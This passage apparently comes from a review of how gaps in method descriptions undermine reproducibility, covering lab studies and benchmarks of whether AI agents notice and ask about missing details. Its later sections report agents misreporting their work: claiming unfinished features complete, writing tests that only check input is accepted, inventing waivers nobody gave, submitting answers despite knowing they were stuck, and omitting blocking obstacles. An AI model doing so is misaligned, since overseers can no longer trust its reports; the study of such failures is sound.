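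How much such a choice matters can depend on the model. Downes and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ye and colleagues gave simulated people the same background facts as prose, as a bullet list or as a table. The format changed the rate of cooperation by as much as 76 percentage points, but by only about one point with DeepSeek-V3. A paper that reports only that the agents had "demographic personas" leaves out the format, which might be decisive or irrelevant, and nobody can tell which without testing it on that model.

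### Details that were in the text

Downes and colleagues also rebuilt one well-documented simulation to see which choices changed its outcome. Its 24 agents play a naming game. Two agents at a time each pick one of two letters, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. Over many rounds, the group usually settles on one letter. The rebuild used a different model from the original. In the baseline version, the letter M won in 35% of 20 runs.

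They then changed one choice at a time. Six of the variants concerned choices that the main text left open, such as whether an agent sees its past games as a table or a story. M won between 30% and 55% of runs in these variants, which is within the range expected from chance with so few runs. The supplementary files settled all but one of these choices, which was what to do with an unusable reply. This gap was immaterial in the sense used earlier, since fewer than 1% of replies were unusable and changing how they were handled made no difference.

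The remaining variant departed from an instruction that the paper does contain. In the original, the model answers as an outside observer predicting a player's move, but a programmer could easily miss this and address the model as the player. In that version, M won all 20 runs and the group converged about three times as fast. The biggest error in this case would have come from careless reading, which a list of the paper's gaps wouldn't have prevented.

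Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found much the same problem in astronomy. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, they had teams of AI agents retrace 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*, working from the public data to the final number. One agent read the paper, others planned the work and wrote the code, and separate agents checked the results. In 11 of the 13 papers, the agents had to make at least one choice that the paper didn't settle.

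A paper counted among the 11 if it had even one such point, whether or not the choice affected the result. Some of the problems the agents listed look like false alarms. For example, they flagged "1,0243" as ambiguous, but the text extraction had probably flattened 1024³. Wang and colleagues warn about such errors, and a human expert reviewed every item they kept. Other problems are plainly real, such as a paper that gives a satellite's orbit as 650 km in one place and 700 km in another.

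They studied a fourteenth paper more closely. In *The Poor Old Heart of the Milky Way* (2022), Rix and colleagues describe a population of old stars around the centre of our galaxy and estimate its spread at about 2.7 kiloparsecs (kpc), or nearly 9,000 light years. The agents confirmed the main finding, that these stars are concentrated towards the centre, but couldn't match the numbers. The paper's selection rule gave them almost 30,000 stars, whereas Rix and colleagues had used 18,000 to 20,000.

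Wang and colleagues then identified three choices that they thought the paper left open: how to select the stars (three options), whether to include the region near the plane of the galaxy, and whether to correct a known bias in the distance measurements. Together these give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible analyses. They fixed all 12 in advance, without using the published value to choose among them, and ran every one. The estimates ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kpc, and only one was about 2.7 kpc. The spread *S* is 1.37 kpc, about half the published value.

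The matching analysis corrected the distance bias. The Gaia space telescope measures a star's parallax, the shift in its apparent position as the Earth circles the Sun. The distance in kiloparsecs (kpc) is roughly 1 divided by the parallax in milliarcseconds (mas). Gaia's parallaxes tend to be slightly too small, and Rix and colleagues reported a correction of +0.02 mas. For a nearby star with a parallax of 1 mas, the correction reduces the distance by only 2%, from 1 kpc to 0.98 kpc. But a star near the centre of the galaxy might have a measured parallax of 0.125 mas, and correcting it to 0.145 mas reduces the distance from 8 kpc to 6.9 kpc.

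The agents extracted the figure of +0.02 mas correctly but didn't apply it, because it appeared in a different part of the paper from the calculation and they didn't work out that it would matter for stars this far away. They made the connection only after the 12 results showed how much the correction changed the answer, whereas an astronomer would probably have made it at once.

This also affects how to interpret the range of 2.16 to 3.53 kpc. Half of the 12 analyses leave out a correction. If the paper reports that correction, leaving it out is arguably not a reasonable reading of the paper, and the spread from the gaps alone may be smaller than 1.37 kpc. The choice of stars is a better example of a gap, because the agents could not find a rule in the paper that gave the published count.

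The match also doesn't prove that Rix and colleagues used that combination of choices. With 12 estimates spread over this range, one could easily land near 2.7 by luck. An agent that knew the published value could also try all 12 and report only the one that fits, and its report would look like a perfect reproduction.

The manuscript by Wang and colleagues has notes marked "to be completed at submission" where the models' names, their settings and the number of runs per paper should be. Readers therefore can't tell which models overlooked the correction, or whether the strongest models of 2026 would have done the same.

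### One protocol in several laboratories

Two laboratories can agree on a protocol and still do different things. The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing, recounts a case that Hines, Bissell and colleagues had described in the journal *Cell Reports*. Laboratories in Berkeley and Boston were working together on breast tissue. Both broke the tissue into single cells and sorted them by type with a machine that reads fluorescent labels. They used the same tissues and protocol but could not get similar results.

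The two groups took a year to find the cause, which was that they stirred the tissue at different speeds while breaking it down. Stirring is such a basic step that neither group had reason to suspect it. In the discussion below the article, one reader suggested that an outside laboratory would have found the difference at once by comparing the written protocols. Another replied that the groups had compared them without success, and found the difference only when they did the experiment side by side.

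Gao, Dong and colleagues (2016) report in *Murine mammary stem/progenitor cell isolation* that they had trouble with the same kind of step when they were new to the field. The fast published methods for breaking down mouse mammary tissue take an hour or two and usually involve chopping and shaking it, while the slow ones leave it in a mild enzyme solution, overnight in the version the team adopted. When they split tissue from the same mice between a fast method and a slow one, the cell type that contains the stem cells made up 0.5% of the cells after the fast method and 8.0% after the slow one.

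They found the results of the fast methods hard to match "without knowing every bit of details from the original authors". They don't conclude that the methods are bad, since the laboratories that developed them had reported good results. The slow method worked for them partly because it needs no chopping or shaking, which leaves a newcomer less to get wrong. A laboratory that can't fill a gap in a procedure can sometimes choose another procedure without that gap, if it doesn't need to follow the original exactly.

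In a larger study, *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays* (Niepel, Hafner and colleagues, 2019), five American research centres measured how a line of human breast cells responds to eight drugs. To minimise differences from the start, one centre sent the others identical samples of the cells, drugs and growth-medium additives, along with a detailed protocol. In the first round, the centres' estimates of a drug's potency, the concentration needed to halve the cells' growth rate, still differed by a factor of up to 200.

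One cause was that a centre did not count living cells under a microscope, as the protocol required, but used a common chemical test that estimates their number from ATP, an energy-carrying molecule. On a scale from −1 to 1, the two methods differed by only 0.03 in the maximum effect of the drug neratinib but by 0.61 for etoposide, because some drugs change how much ATP a living cell contains. A centre that had compared the methods on neratinib alone would have found the substitution safe. Niepel and colleagues warn that a pilot study with a few drugs can justify a change that later goes wrong with others.

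That substitution departed from the text, but another cause was closer to a gap. The centres that did count cells used different image-analysis software, some of which counted dead cells as living. Niepel and colleagues concluded that all the centres should have used the same software, though manufacturers often build it into their microscopes. Timing also mattered, though again only for some drugs. Over a 50-hour experiment, the measured effect of neratinib changed greatly while that of etoposide stayed nearly constant, so taking readings late would change the result mainly for neratinib.

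Two years after the study's first experiments, a newly hired technician with no experience of these tests followed the protocol at the lead centre and got results as consistent as those of an experienced scientist, using the same automated equipment. Differences between the centres also shrank, although one still used the chemical test. A written procedure can therefore work well for a newcomer, but in this case it took a long investigation to find out which details it had to specify.

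### Other reasons for failure

A complete description of the methods would not have made every experiment reproducible. *Reproducibility2020* (Freedman, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2017) groups the sources of irreproducible results in biomedical research into four categories: study design and analysis, reagents and reference materials, laboratory protocols, and reporting and review. Missing steps fall mainly under protocols. A study with too few animals can produce a false result however well the researchers describe it, and an exact repetition that failed to reproduce that result would then be correct.

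Materials with the same label can differ. Undark (2016) reported that a widely used line of breast cancer cells grew in a flat cobblestone pattern at Johns Hopkins University but looked quite different at Brown University. The researchers traced the problem to genetic differences between cells that should have been the same. Niepel and colleagues expected a similar result, but in their study genetic differences between cell samples mattered less than differences between centres. The Scholarly Kitchen mentions several laboratories that spent nearly a year on conflicting results before they found that batches of collagen from a single supplier varied. Authors could not have included this variation in a method section before someone discovered it.

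Better reporting doesn't always go with better results either. Angermeir and colleagues looked for features that might make a study easier to reproduce, such as stating the exact model version, and found none that was related to success. But so few studies ran at all that they could easily have missed a real effect. They also checked articles whose code had earned a "reusable" badge from reviewers. Half of these no longer met the badge's requirements a year later, or had never met them.

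None of these projects can show what share of failures missing detail causes. In a survey that Freedman and colleagues cite, nearly half of the researchers said incomplete protocol descriptions hindered attempts to repeat experiments, but the survey measured opinion. When a replication fails, the effect of missing details is usually hard to separate from different materials, different skills and doubts about the original finding. The stirring case is unusual because the two groups could keep working side by side until they found the cause. To isolate the effect of a gap, researchers would have to give the same implementer the same task with and without the missing detail, which is expensive in mouse experiments but easy in coding tasks.

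## Whether agents notice gaps

Ma and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on a small scale. They took 20 pieces of research code, such as a data-preparation rule or a score calculation, from projects with a finished paper and working code. They described each piece but left out one necessary detail or made it vague. GPT-5.6 Sol then turned each description into a full specification and the specification into code, once without the detail and once with it supplied.

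| Outcome | Detail missing | Detail supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The code ran | 70% | 95% |
| The code passed every test | 45% | 85% |
| The code matched the intended method | 30% | 90% |

Without the detail, 14 programs ran but only six matched the intended method, so at least eight ran with a different one. Nine passed every test, so at least three of those used the wrong method. The 90% is an upper bound on what asking could achieve, because the model received both a description of the gap and the correct answer. In practice, an agent has to notice the gap, ask a question that covers it and get a usable reply.

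In a related test with 50 real gaps, human judges looked only at the specifications. Among specifications the model wrote from incomplete descriptions, 14% contained the missing detail and 6% contained an unsupported assumption. Most of the others evidently left the choice open. That does little harm in a specification, but whoever writes the code then has to make the choice.

### Finding one gap in a description

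These tests are a side study to IdeaAmbig, the benchmark behind the readiness test. It has 660 descriptions of machine-learning methods, each with one gap that makes it fail the test. Of these, 163 have real gaps. Ma and colleagues took 121 from GitHub discussions where a paper's researchers had answered a question about the method, and 42 from reports by people who had tried to reproduce a paper. The other 497 have seeded gaps, which Ma and colleagues made by changing one known detail in a complete description. Each incomplete description also has a complete version.

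In three tasks, the 13 models judged whether a description was complete, named the gap in an incomplete one, and, once told the gap, wrote a question about it or an instruction for looking up the answer. They worked from the description alone, without the paper or the code. Claude Opus 4.8 marked their answers. On a sample of 100, it agreed with human judges 86% of the time about whether an answer named the right gap.

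GPT-5.6 Sol did best on all three tasks. It judged 200 real descriptions, half of them complete, and was right about 67.5% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. It accepted 31% of the incomplete descriptions and rejected 34% of the complete ones. Only three of the 200 verdicts were both correct and backed by a fully valid reason. When the gaps were seeded, it accepted only 5% of the incomplete descriptions and rejected 22% of the complete ones, so a test that uses only seeded gaps may make a model look better than it is.

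The value of such verdicts depends on how common gaps are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 descriptions are incomplete. At its error rates for real descriptions, the model would flag 69 of those 100 and 306 of the 900 complete ones, so only 18% of its flags would be right. If 900 of the 1,000 were incomplete, 95% of its flags would be right. Whole papers are probably closer to the second case, since Errington and colleagues couldn't write a full protocol for any of their 193 cancer experiments without asking questions. But a researcher who already expects gaps learns little from hearing that a paper has one, and needs to know where it is.

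The model was much worse at that. It named the right gap in 16.0% of the real cases, a neighbouring choice in 17.8%, and something else in the remaining 66.3%. When Ma and colleagues no longer required it to sort the gap into one of three types and ten subtypes, it still found only 40.5% of the gaps. That figure is the better guide to practice, because a person who receives a report hardly needs the label.

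Some of the wrong answers look reasonable. One description of a program that finds distinctive points in images left out the last layer, which produces 65 scores for each cell of the image. GPT-5.6 Sol instead pointed to the phrase "8 × 8 cell grid", which could mean cells of 8 × 8 pixels or a grid of 64 cells over the whole image. That seems a fair question, though the missing number would probably have made the meaning clear, since 65 scores per cell is close to the 64 pixels in a cell of 8 × 8 pixels.

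To check for such cases, two annotators searched every description for gaps before they saw the official gap. They found a second, equally important gap in only 4.9% of the real descriptions, which Ma and colleagues then repaired or dropped. By the annotators' standard, most of the model's other answers were false alarms, because the text was complete enough.

People did better than the models. Two machine-learning researchers reviewed 50 of the real descriptions, with a third settling disagreements. They scored 52% on a stricter measure that also requires the correct type and subtype, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.6% across all 163 descriptions. Some of the researchers' errors may have come from wrong labels.

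Repeated attempts helped little. When the model tried five times, at least one attempt named the right gap in 23.3% of cases. When it then picked the best of its five answers, it was right in only 8.0% of cases, worse than with a single attempt. However, all the attempts ran at the setting that makes a model's output least random, so they may have been too similar to show what more varied attempts could find.

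A real paper usually has several gaps, which makes it easier to find at least one. Ma and colleagues wrote 50 descriptions with two deliberate gaps each and let the model list as many as it was confident about. It found at least one gap in 64% of the descriptions and both in 8%. A list of gaps from such a model will often contain something useful, but a researcher shouldn't treat it as complete.

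The models were far better at asking about a gap than at finding one. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a good question or instruction in 80.6% of the real cases when it was told the gap, but in only 13.6% when it had to find the gap itself. In both conditions, it almost never built an unsupported assumption into the question. It usually failed by asking for too little. In one case, it asked which of two inputs should receive some extra variables, but did not ask about a setting that might have to change if the answer was the first input.

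The model was better at writing a question about a gap than at looking up the answer. In 20 cases where the paper contained the missing detail, Ma and colleagues told the model what the gap was and let it search the paper with up to ten tool calls. It found the detail in nine cases and cited a supporting passage in only five of those. An agent that searches before it asks may therefore still ask for something that is in the text.

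### Agents that can ask for help

An agent at work can explore its surroundings and ask questions along the way, which IdeaAmbig doesn't allow. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with 300 tasks. Half are changes to large software projects, and the other half are questions the agent must answer by writing a database query in SQL.

Human annotators put three to five gaps into each task. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing information, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that gives no time limit. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, which people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones. The agent could question a simulated colleague, a language model that had the list of gaps and answered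 only questions about them.

The table shows the share of tasks each model passed in at least one of three attempts, first with every detail supplied and then when it had to decide whether to ask. Recall is the share of real gaps that the agent asked about. All four models date from early 2026.

| Model | SQL: details supplied | SQL: must ask | SQL: recall | Software: details supplied | Software: must ask | Software: recall |
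|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 72% | 3% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 64% | 2% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 88% | 7% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 69% | 12% | 36% |

Recall is a better measure of how often agents noticed gaps than the pass rate. An agent had to resolve every gap in a task to pass it, so the large fall in pass rates exaggerates how rarely agents noticed gaps. An agent with a 62% chance of noticing each of four gaps, independently of the others, would notice all four in only about 15% of attempts (0.62⁴). Even with a 90% chance per gap, it would notice all four in just 66%.

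Guessing also fails more often on this benchmark than in ordinary work, where a sensible default is often right. Elfeki and colleagues rejected gaps that an agent could fill by searching or by a lucky guess, and kept only tasks that their reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking. The results therefore measure how well the agents noticed gaps that they couldn't fill by guessing, not how often silent guesses are wrong in general.

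Some agents asked many questions that didn't concern a real gap. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that did. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a precision of 28%. GPT-5.3-Codex had 69% but asked about few of the gaps. On the SQL tasks, Claude had the higher precision, at 62% compared with 25% for GPT-5.3-Codex. These figures are somewhat harsh, because even a sensible question counted as a miss if it was about something the annotators hadn't listed.

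No model asked about even half of the gaps in the software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models know so much general engineering practice that they confidently rely on it, whereas a database question often depends on an organisation's own terms, such as "quick pit stop", which no textbook defines. If they are right, knowledge can hide a gap from an agent, much as the Glasgow physicists' habits hid the importance of a short thread.

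*Ambig-SWE*, another study of coding agents, similarly found that models had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones. When they interacted with the user about incomplete instructions, they performed up to 74% better than when working alone.

Some agents do ask often. In *CLEAT* (2026), an agent trained to seek clarification asked before answering 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test. Across both vague and clear instructions, it decided correctly whether to ask 84% of the time. These instructions came from users, though, and a vague request is probably easier to spot than one missing operation in an otherwise detailed method.

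### Gaps that surface during the work

The timing of an agent's search for gaps matters as much as the quality of the search. Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL tasks with the question tool but without the database, the query tool or the notes on the organisation's terms, so it had to find the gaps by reading the request. Its recall fell from 63% to 11%.

One request involved filtering by an "overall" rating, but the database had seven rating columns with similar labels, so the agent could notice the ambiguity only after opening the database. Recall fell least for contradictions, since the conflicting statements are often in the request itself.

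Elfeki and colleagues designed the tasks so that gaps would emerge this way, so the drop from 63% to 11% isn't an estimate for ordinary procedures. Shafique and colleagues saw the same thing without planting any gaps. When they rebuilt the Linux utilities, Claude Opus 4.8 listed many ambiguities for the human operator before coding, especially for the larger programs. But many important ones became apparent only when the agents were writing the code, because two features interacted or the program needed a concrete choice.

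By then the agents had more evidence, but it wasn't always consistent. Some manuals contradicted themselves, and some of the original project's tests required behaviour that no manual described. When neither the manual nor the tests settled a point, the operator could settle it by running the original utility on the same input. An agent that reproduces a paper usually has no such reference.

An agent that reads a procedure once, reports the gaps and then works without interruption will miss many of them. Reading first is still worthwhile because the agent can catch contradictions and obvious omissions before it starts work. But it also has to keep checking as it works, and the last useful moment to report a gap is just before the first step that depends on it.

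### Gaps that do not stop the work

Agents handle a gap differently depending on whether they can continue without an answer. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 computer tasks, each written in seven versions. One version is complete, and in the others the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) are either ambiguous or missing. The study tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. Every combination was run three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

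When the goal was unclear, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73. A person who checked only for completion would have seen almost no difference in the second case.

The 73 points need careful interpretation because Huang and colleagues held the agents to the full set of constraints even in versions that didn't mention them. An agent can't be blamed for breaking a rule it had no way of knowing. Other versions did contain a hint. For example, one scheduling task prohibited clearly secret material but described tools for reading people's profiles as resources for the job, so an agent could have asked whether the profiles were allowed.

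Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of an answer by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version. By this estimate, answers would have helped agents finish some of the work they left undone but prevented few of the violations. The agents mostly followed the rules when they had the complete version, so they must seldom have asked questions in the runs where they broke the rules. How often an agent asked depended more on the harness than on the model, so the same model may report gaps in one product and not in another.

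The laboratory agent that Angelopoulos and colleagues built for EOS made errors of the same kind, mostly because it made assumptions instead of asking the scientist. In a vial-weighing task, it assumed that the balance didn't need zeroing. In the colour-mixing task, it decided arbitrarily whether a setting could take any value or only certain ones. EOS's range checks don't catch such choices, and all ten vial-weighing protocols counted as correct in the evaluation.

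The most serious case involved a procedure for purifying a drug compound by crystallisation. The agent was asked to "optimize crystallization" without a definition of success. It optimised only yield, whereas the chemists who had built the original system optimised yield, purity and impurity removal together. A higher yield of impure crystals could therefore have looked like progress.

When Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the agent with its question tool on this task, it noticed that the request gave no objectives and asked about them before writing the protocol. In several trials it also asked whether to separate a slow calibration step so that the laboratory wouldn't have to repeat it in every run. Angelopoulos and colleagues don't report whether the tool was available in the runs that went wrong. If it wasn't, some of these errors came from having no way to ask, and the agent's judgement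 may be better than the error list suggests.

### Overlooking what the text states

An agent can also make its own choice where the text has already specified one. *SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,491 specific statements about how the methods work in 30 machine-learning papers from 2025, such as the value of a setting or the order of training stages. Agents wrote code from the papers, and a language model scored the code against each statement. Code scored 1 if it matched the statement, 0 if it contradicted or omitted it, and something in between if it matched partially.

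The best of 12 combinations of model and supporting software averaged 0.301. The agents did best on numbers, which they could copy, and worst on experimental setups, where a single statement can cover a dataset, a comparison method and a scoring rule. Papers that compare existing methods spread the details of the setup across appendices, and scores on these papers were among the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strongest of the four models and GPT-4o, from 2024, was the weakest, so current agents would very likely score higher.

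Many of the failures would be hard to see from outside. About 39% of the individual scores were zero. By a rough keyword count, 41% of those zeros were for code that used the right names but did something else, and another 16% were for code that had only a placeholder.

None of these details was a gap, but an agent that overlooks them may make up a value the paper already gives, or report a gap that the appendix fills. It will also miss contradictions, because noticing one requires reading both passages. An agent that never reaches the appendix of the invented review paper will train for 10 epochs without questioning the number, because it hasn't seen that the appendix says 5.

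### Noticing without reporting

Agents may fail to mention a problem they notice, or fail to notice it at all. Elfeki and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failures from their benchmark by cause. The two GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs, which accounted for 76–88% of their reasoning errors on the SQL tasks. Letting them ask questions barely changed this, because they rarely detected that anything was missing.

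Claude Opus 4.6 failed differently. In 45% of what Elfeki and colleagues call its alignment failures, which are only some of its unsuccessful runs, its written reasoning acknowledged that it was stuck, but it submitted an answer anyway. The GPT models needed a better way to detect gaps, whereas in these cases Claude already had the information and needed to act on it or at least report it. A user who sees only the final answer can't tell the two failures apart.

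Shafique and colleagues also found that their agents' progress reports were often unreliable. The agents reported features as complete when they had only partly written them. In their version of less, a program for paging through text, eleven options had no effect because the program read and stored them but never used them. Four rounds of auditing by other agents did not catch this, and neither did a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some of the tests the agents wrote checked only that the program accepted an option.

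The agents also often skipped a feature by claiming that someone had waived it, when neither the plan nor the operator had. This is worse than a silent assumption, where the agent makes a choice without telling anyone, because the record contains an approval that nobody gave. Shafique and colleagues recommend treating an agent's claims as hypotheses to verify.

The newest OpenAI model in IdeaAmbig, HiL-Bench or AM-Bench is GPT-5.6, which is older than the GPT-6 series, so current models may notice more gaps than these results suggest, though they may not report more. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A missing file is hard to overlook, unlike an ambiguous phrase, so these omissions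 are probably more a failure to report than a failure to notice. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

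## Methods for finding gaps

An agent that has to notice gaps unprompted will miss many of them. Its developers can help it find more by changing the task so that a gap shows up as something easier to spot, such as an empty box in a form or two programs with different outputs.

### Required fields

Protocol languages write laboratory procedures in a structured format, so a missing temperature is as easy to see as an empty box on a form. *A universal system for digitization and automatic execution of the chemical synthesis literature* (Mehr, Craven and colleagues, 2020) introduced XDL, a language that describes a chemical synthesis as a series of steps such as "add", "evaporate" and "separate". The 2020 version has 44 kinds of step, each with properties such as a volume or a time. A program called SynthReader translates published procedures into XDL. It labels the reagents, amounts and temperatures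 in the text, picks out the actions, and converts each action into one or more steps.

Chemists often leave some of these properties out of their procedures, and SynthReader fills in some of them. When a procedure calls for heating a solvent under reflux (at its boiling point), the program takes the temperature from a table of physical properties. An editor then shows the chemist each step, including the values the software filled in, as an English sentence with editable parts, such as "Dry contents of reactor for 1 h". The chemist can correct a value or add a missing one before the robot starts. But Mehr and colleagues don't describe any mark that distinguishes inferred values from those in the original text, so a chemist who wanted to tell them apart would have to compare the steps with the original.

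Shi, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Expert-level protocol translation for self-driving labs*, tried to remove the chemist from this process with a translator they call "human-free". It fills in values that the text gives only by convention, such as "room temperature", and values that the text omits, such as the speed of a centrifuge. For omitted values, it draws on a collection of other protocols. On 75 experiments from five fields, its output averaged above 85% on every measure of similarity to translations by human experts. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the translator has no step for asking the user questions.

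One of their demonstrations is a recipe for pasta Bolognese. The cook should keep the pan on "medium to high heat", add the wine slowly and let the sauce simmer for 5–10 minutes. In the translated program these become 325 °F, 1 mL per second and 7.5 minutes. All three values are sensible, but the program doesn't distinguish them from the 300 °F for heating the oil, which came from the recipe. The program also omits the recipe's instruction not to stir, and it puts the onions in a different container from the oil. Someone who saw only the program would have no reason to question any of this.

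A required field exposes a gap only while it is empty, because a default filled in by software turns the gap into an unstated assumption. *Process-Level Representation of Scientific Protocols with Interactive Annotation* (2021) suggests leaving the field blank and asking, as for a "swirl" step whose protocol gives neither a speed nor a duration. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues apply the same idea to the parameters of an agent's software tools. They separate what the user has left unspecified from what the model is unsure about, since only the user can settle the former.

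Filling in every field doesn't guarantee a working procedure. In *Digitization and validation of a chemical synthesis literature database in the ChemPU*, Rohrbach, Šiaučiulis and colleagues (2022) translated 103 reactions into the language XDL and ran 53 of them on robots. Writing in XDL required them to specify details that prose often omits, such as how many times to evacuate the flask and refill it with inert gas. Many of the procedures came from *Organic Syntheses*, a journal in which independent chemists repeat each procedure before publication, yet some still needed further development. XDL gives chemists an exact place to record missing information once they have found it but, as Rohrbach and colleagues point out, doesn't supply that information itself.

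The language also has fields only for what its designers thought of. A field for stirring speed might have spared the Berkeley and Boston laboratories a year of conflicting results, but nobody would have designed one for the skin grease on the thread that held the sapphire crystal. For the review classifier, a form could expose the missing seed and the missing cutoff for "very short", but probably not the other two gaps. Someone could enter "F1" under "metric" and the method section's 10 under "epochs" with no sign that the appendix has 5.

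### Comparing independent readings

If several people implement the same text and their programs behave differently, the text may have a gap. *Semi-Automated Protocol Disambiguation and Code Generation* (Yen, Lévai and colleagues, 2020) examined programs by 39 graduate students who had implemented ICMP, the set of rules behind the network tool ping, from its official specification. Only 24 of the programs worked with the Linux version of ping. One cause was a sentence about the checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect a damaged message. The sentence specifies where in the message the calculation starts but not where it ends, and the students used seven different ranges. Anyone who compared their programs could have found this gap without knowing the correct range.

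Yen and colleagues built a system called SAGE that looks for ambiguity before anyone writes code. It derives every grammatical reading of a sentence and discards readings that break known conventions, in some cases reducing 56 readings to one. If several remain, a person has to rewrite the sentence. In the ICMP specification, SAGE found five such sentences. It also found six whose code failed its tests, all variants of a single sentence. After people clarified the text, SAGE produced code that worked with the standard Linux tools.

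Comparing a sentence's grammatical readings can reveal that it has two meanings, but is less useful for finding missing details. For example, "We measured F1" has only one parse, even though it omits how F1 was calculated. SAGE relied on tests to find omissions, but writing such tests requires knowing the correct output, which an agent reproducing a paper seldom knows for each step.

*ClarifyGPT* (2023) describes a method that finds unclear requests by comparing programs with each other, so it needs no correct answer to check them against. A language model writes several programs from the same request, and the system runs them all on the same inputs. If the outputs match, the method treats the request as clear. If they differ, it groups the programs by output, takes one from each group, and has the model write a question based on the differences.

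In the review classifier, three copies of an agent might each write the scoring function and apply it to the same predictions. If two compute macro F1 and get 0.67, and the third computes micro F1 and gets 0.87, that is a reason to ask which F1 the researchers meant. This check works only if the two readings give different scores on the inputs. If the test set had 100 reviews in each category, and the classifier gave each label to 100 reviews and got 90 of them right, macro and micro F1 would both be 0.90 and the disagreement would not show.

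The bigger weakness is that the copies may all make the same choice. Suppose each copy independently picks macro F1 with probability *p* and micro F1 otherwise. The chance that all *n* copies agree is

*p*<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If programmers in a field are evenly split (*p* = 0.5), five of them would all agree only 6% of the time, so comparing their programs would nearly always expose the gap. But copies of one model have learned from the same examples. If most of those examples used macro F1, *p* might be 0.95 for every copy, and five copies would agree 77% of the time. It would take 45 copies to have a 90% chance of seeing a disagreement. If the researchers had used micro F1, most sets of five copies would agree on the wrong answer, and their agreement would look like evidence that the text was clear. Using models from different companies should help somewhat, but they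 have probably learned from much of the same public code.

The comparison also produces false alarms, because two programs can differ when one of them simply has a bug. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, tried to fix this by testing one question at a time. Their method, also called CONTRA, works as follows:

1. A model lists possible questions about the request and writes two plausible answers to each.
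2. It drops questions that don't affect what the program must do, and questions that the request already answers. To drop one as answered, it has to cite the passage.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other.
4. It runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if two of the three programs in a group agree on it, which filters out most isolated bugs.
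5. It keeps the question if the two groups give different outputs on at least one input.

For the F1 question, one group of programs would give 0.67 and the other 0.87. The model's preference for macro F1 no longer hides this difference, because half of the programs have to use micro F1. But the preference can still keep the model from listing the question at the start, if it never considers micro F1.

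Fang and colleagues tested the method on 419 programming tasks with known gaps and 80 complete ones, allowing up to five questions per task. The table shows their results for GPT-5.5.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Final programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides for itself what to ask | 15% | 59% | 62.5% |
| ClarifyGPT | 29% | 20% | 64.0% |
| CONTRA | 37% | 50% | 64.6% |

ClarifyGPT found more of the gaps than the unaided model, but four out of five of its questions did not identify a gap. Its recall also varied between models, from 37% with GPT-5-mini to 18% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. CONTRA did better but still missed nearly two thirds of the gaps, partly because the number of questions was limited. Averaged over four models, the questions that passed all the checks covered 50% of the gaps, but only 22% of those questions were useful. Choosing up to five to ask reduced recall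 to 38% and raised precision to 45%.

CONTRA more than doubled the unaided model's recall but raised the share of correct programs (last column) by only two percentage points. In many of these tasks, the model's default was probably what the user wanted. The benefit should be larger where defaults usually fail, as in the tasks that Elfeki and colleagues chose because agents couldn't guess the answers.

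### A separate checker

An agent writing code has to interrupt its work to ask a question. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) gives the job of noticing missing information to a second agent. One agent explores the project and edits the code, while the other follows the record of that work and decides when they need something from the user. The researchers tested the pair on a version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests, that had less detailed instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair resolved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask.

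*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article about the study, reports that agents that could not ask questions resolved 54.8% of tasks, and agents with the full instructions resolved 70.4%. The pair, at 69.4%, therefore made up nearly all of the loss from the missing details. It asked most of its questions in the early and middle stages, whereas the single agent asked 44% of its questions late, after it had committed to an approach. Asking more questions didn't necessarily help. On tasks where they asked any questions, pairs built on another model, Kimi K2.6, asked about 8.7 per task, against 3.1 for Claude, but they also resolved 69.4% of tasks.

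The arrangement did less well on the tasks that Fang and colleagues used. There it raised GPT-5.5's recall from 15% to 20% but lowered precision from 59% to 34%, and the share of correct programs rose by about one percentage point. This may be because the two sets of tasks have different kinds of gap. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025) describes making a vague version of SWE-bench Verified by having a model summarise each report and drop much of the detail. If Edwards and Schuster used similar tasks, almost any reasonable question would have recovered something useful. When a paper omits one setting, only a question about that setting would help, and a checker built on the same model as the coder may well fill it in as automatically as the coder does.

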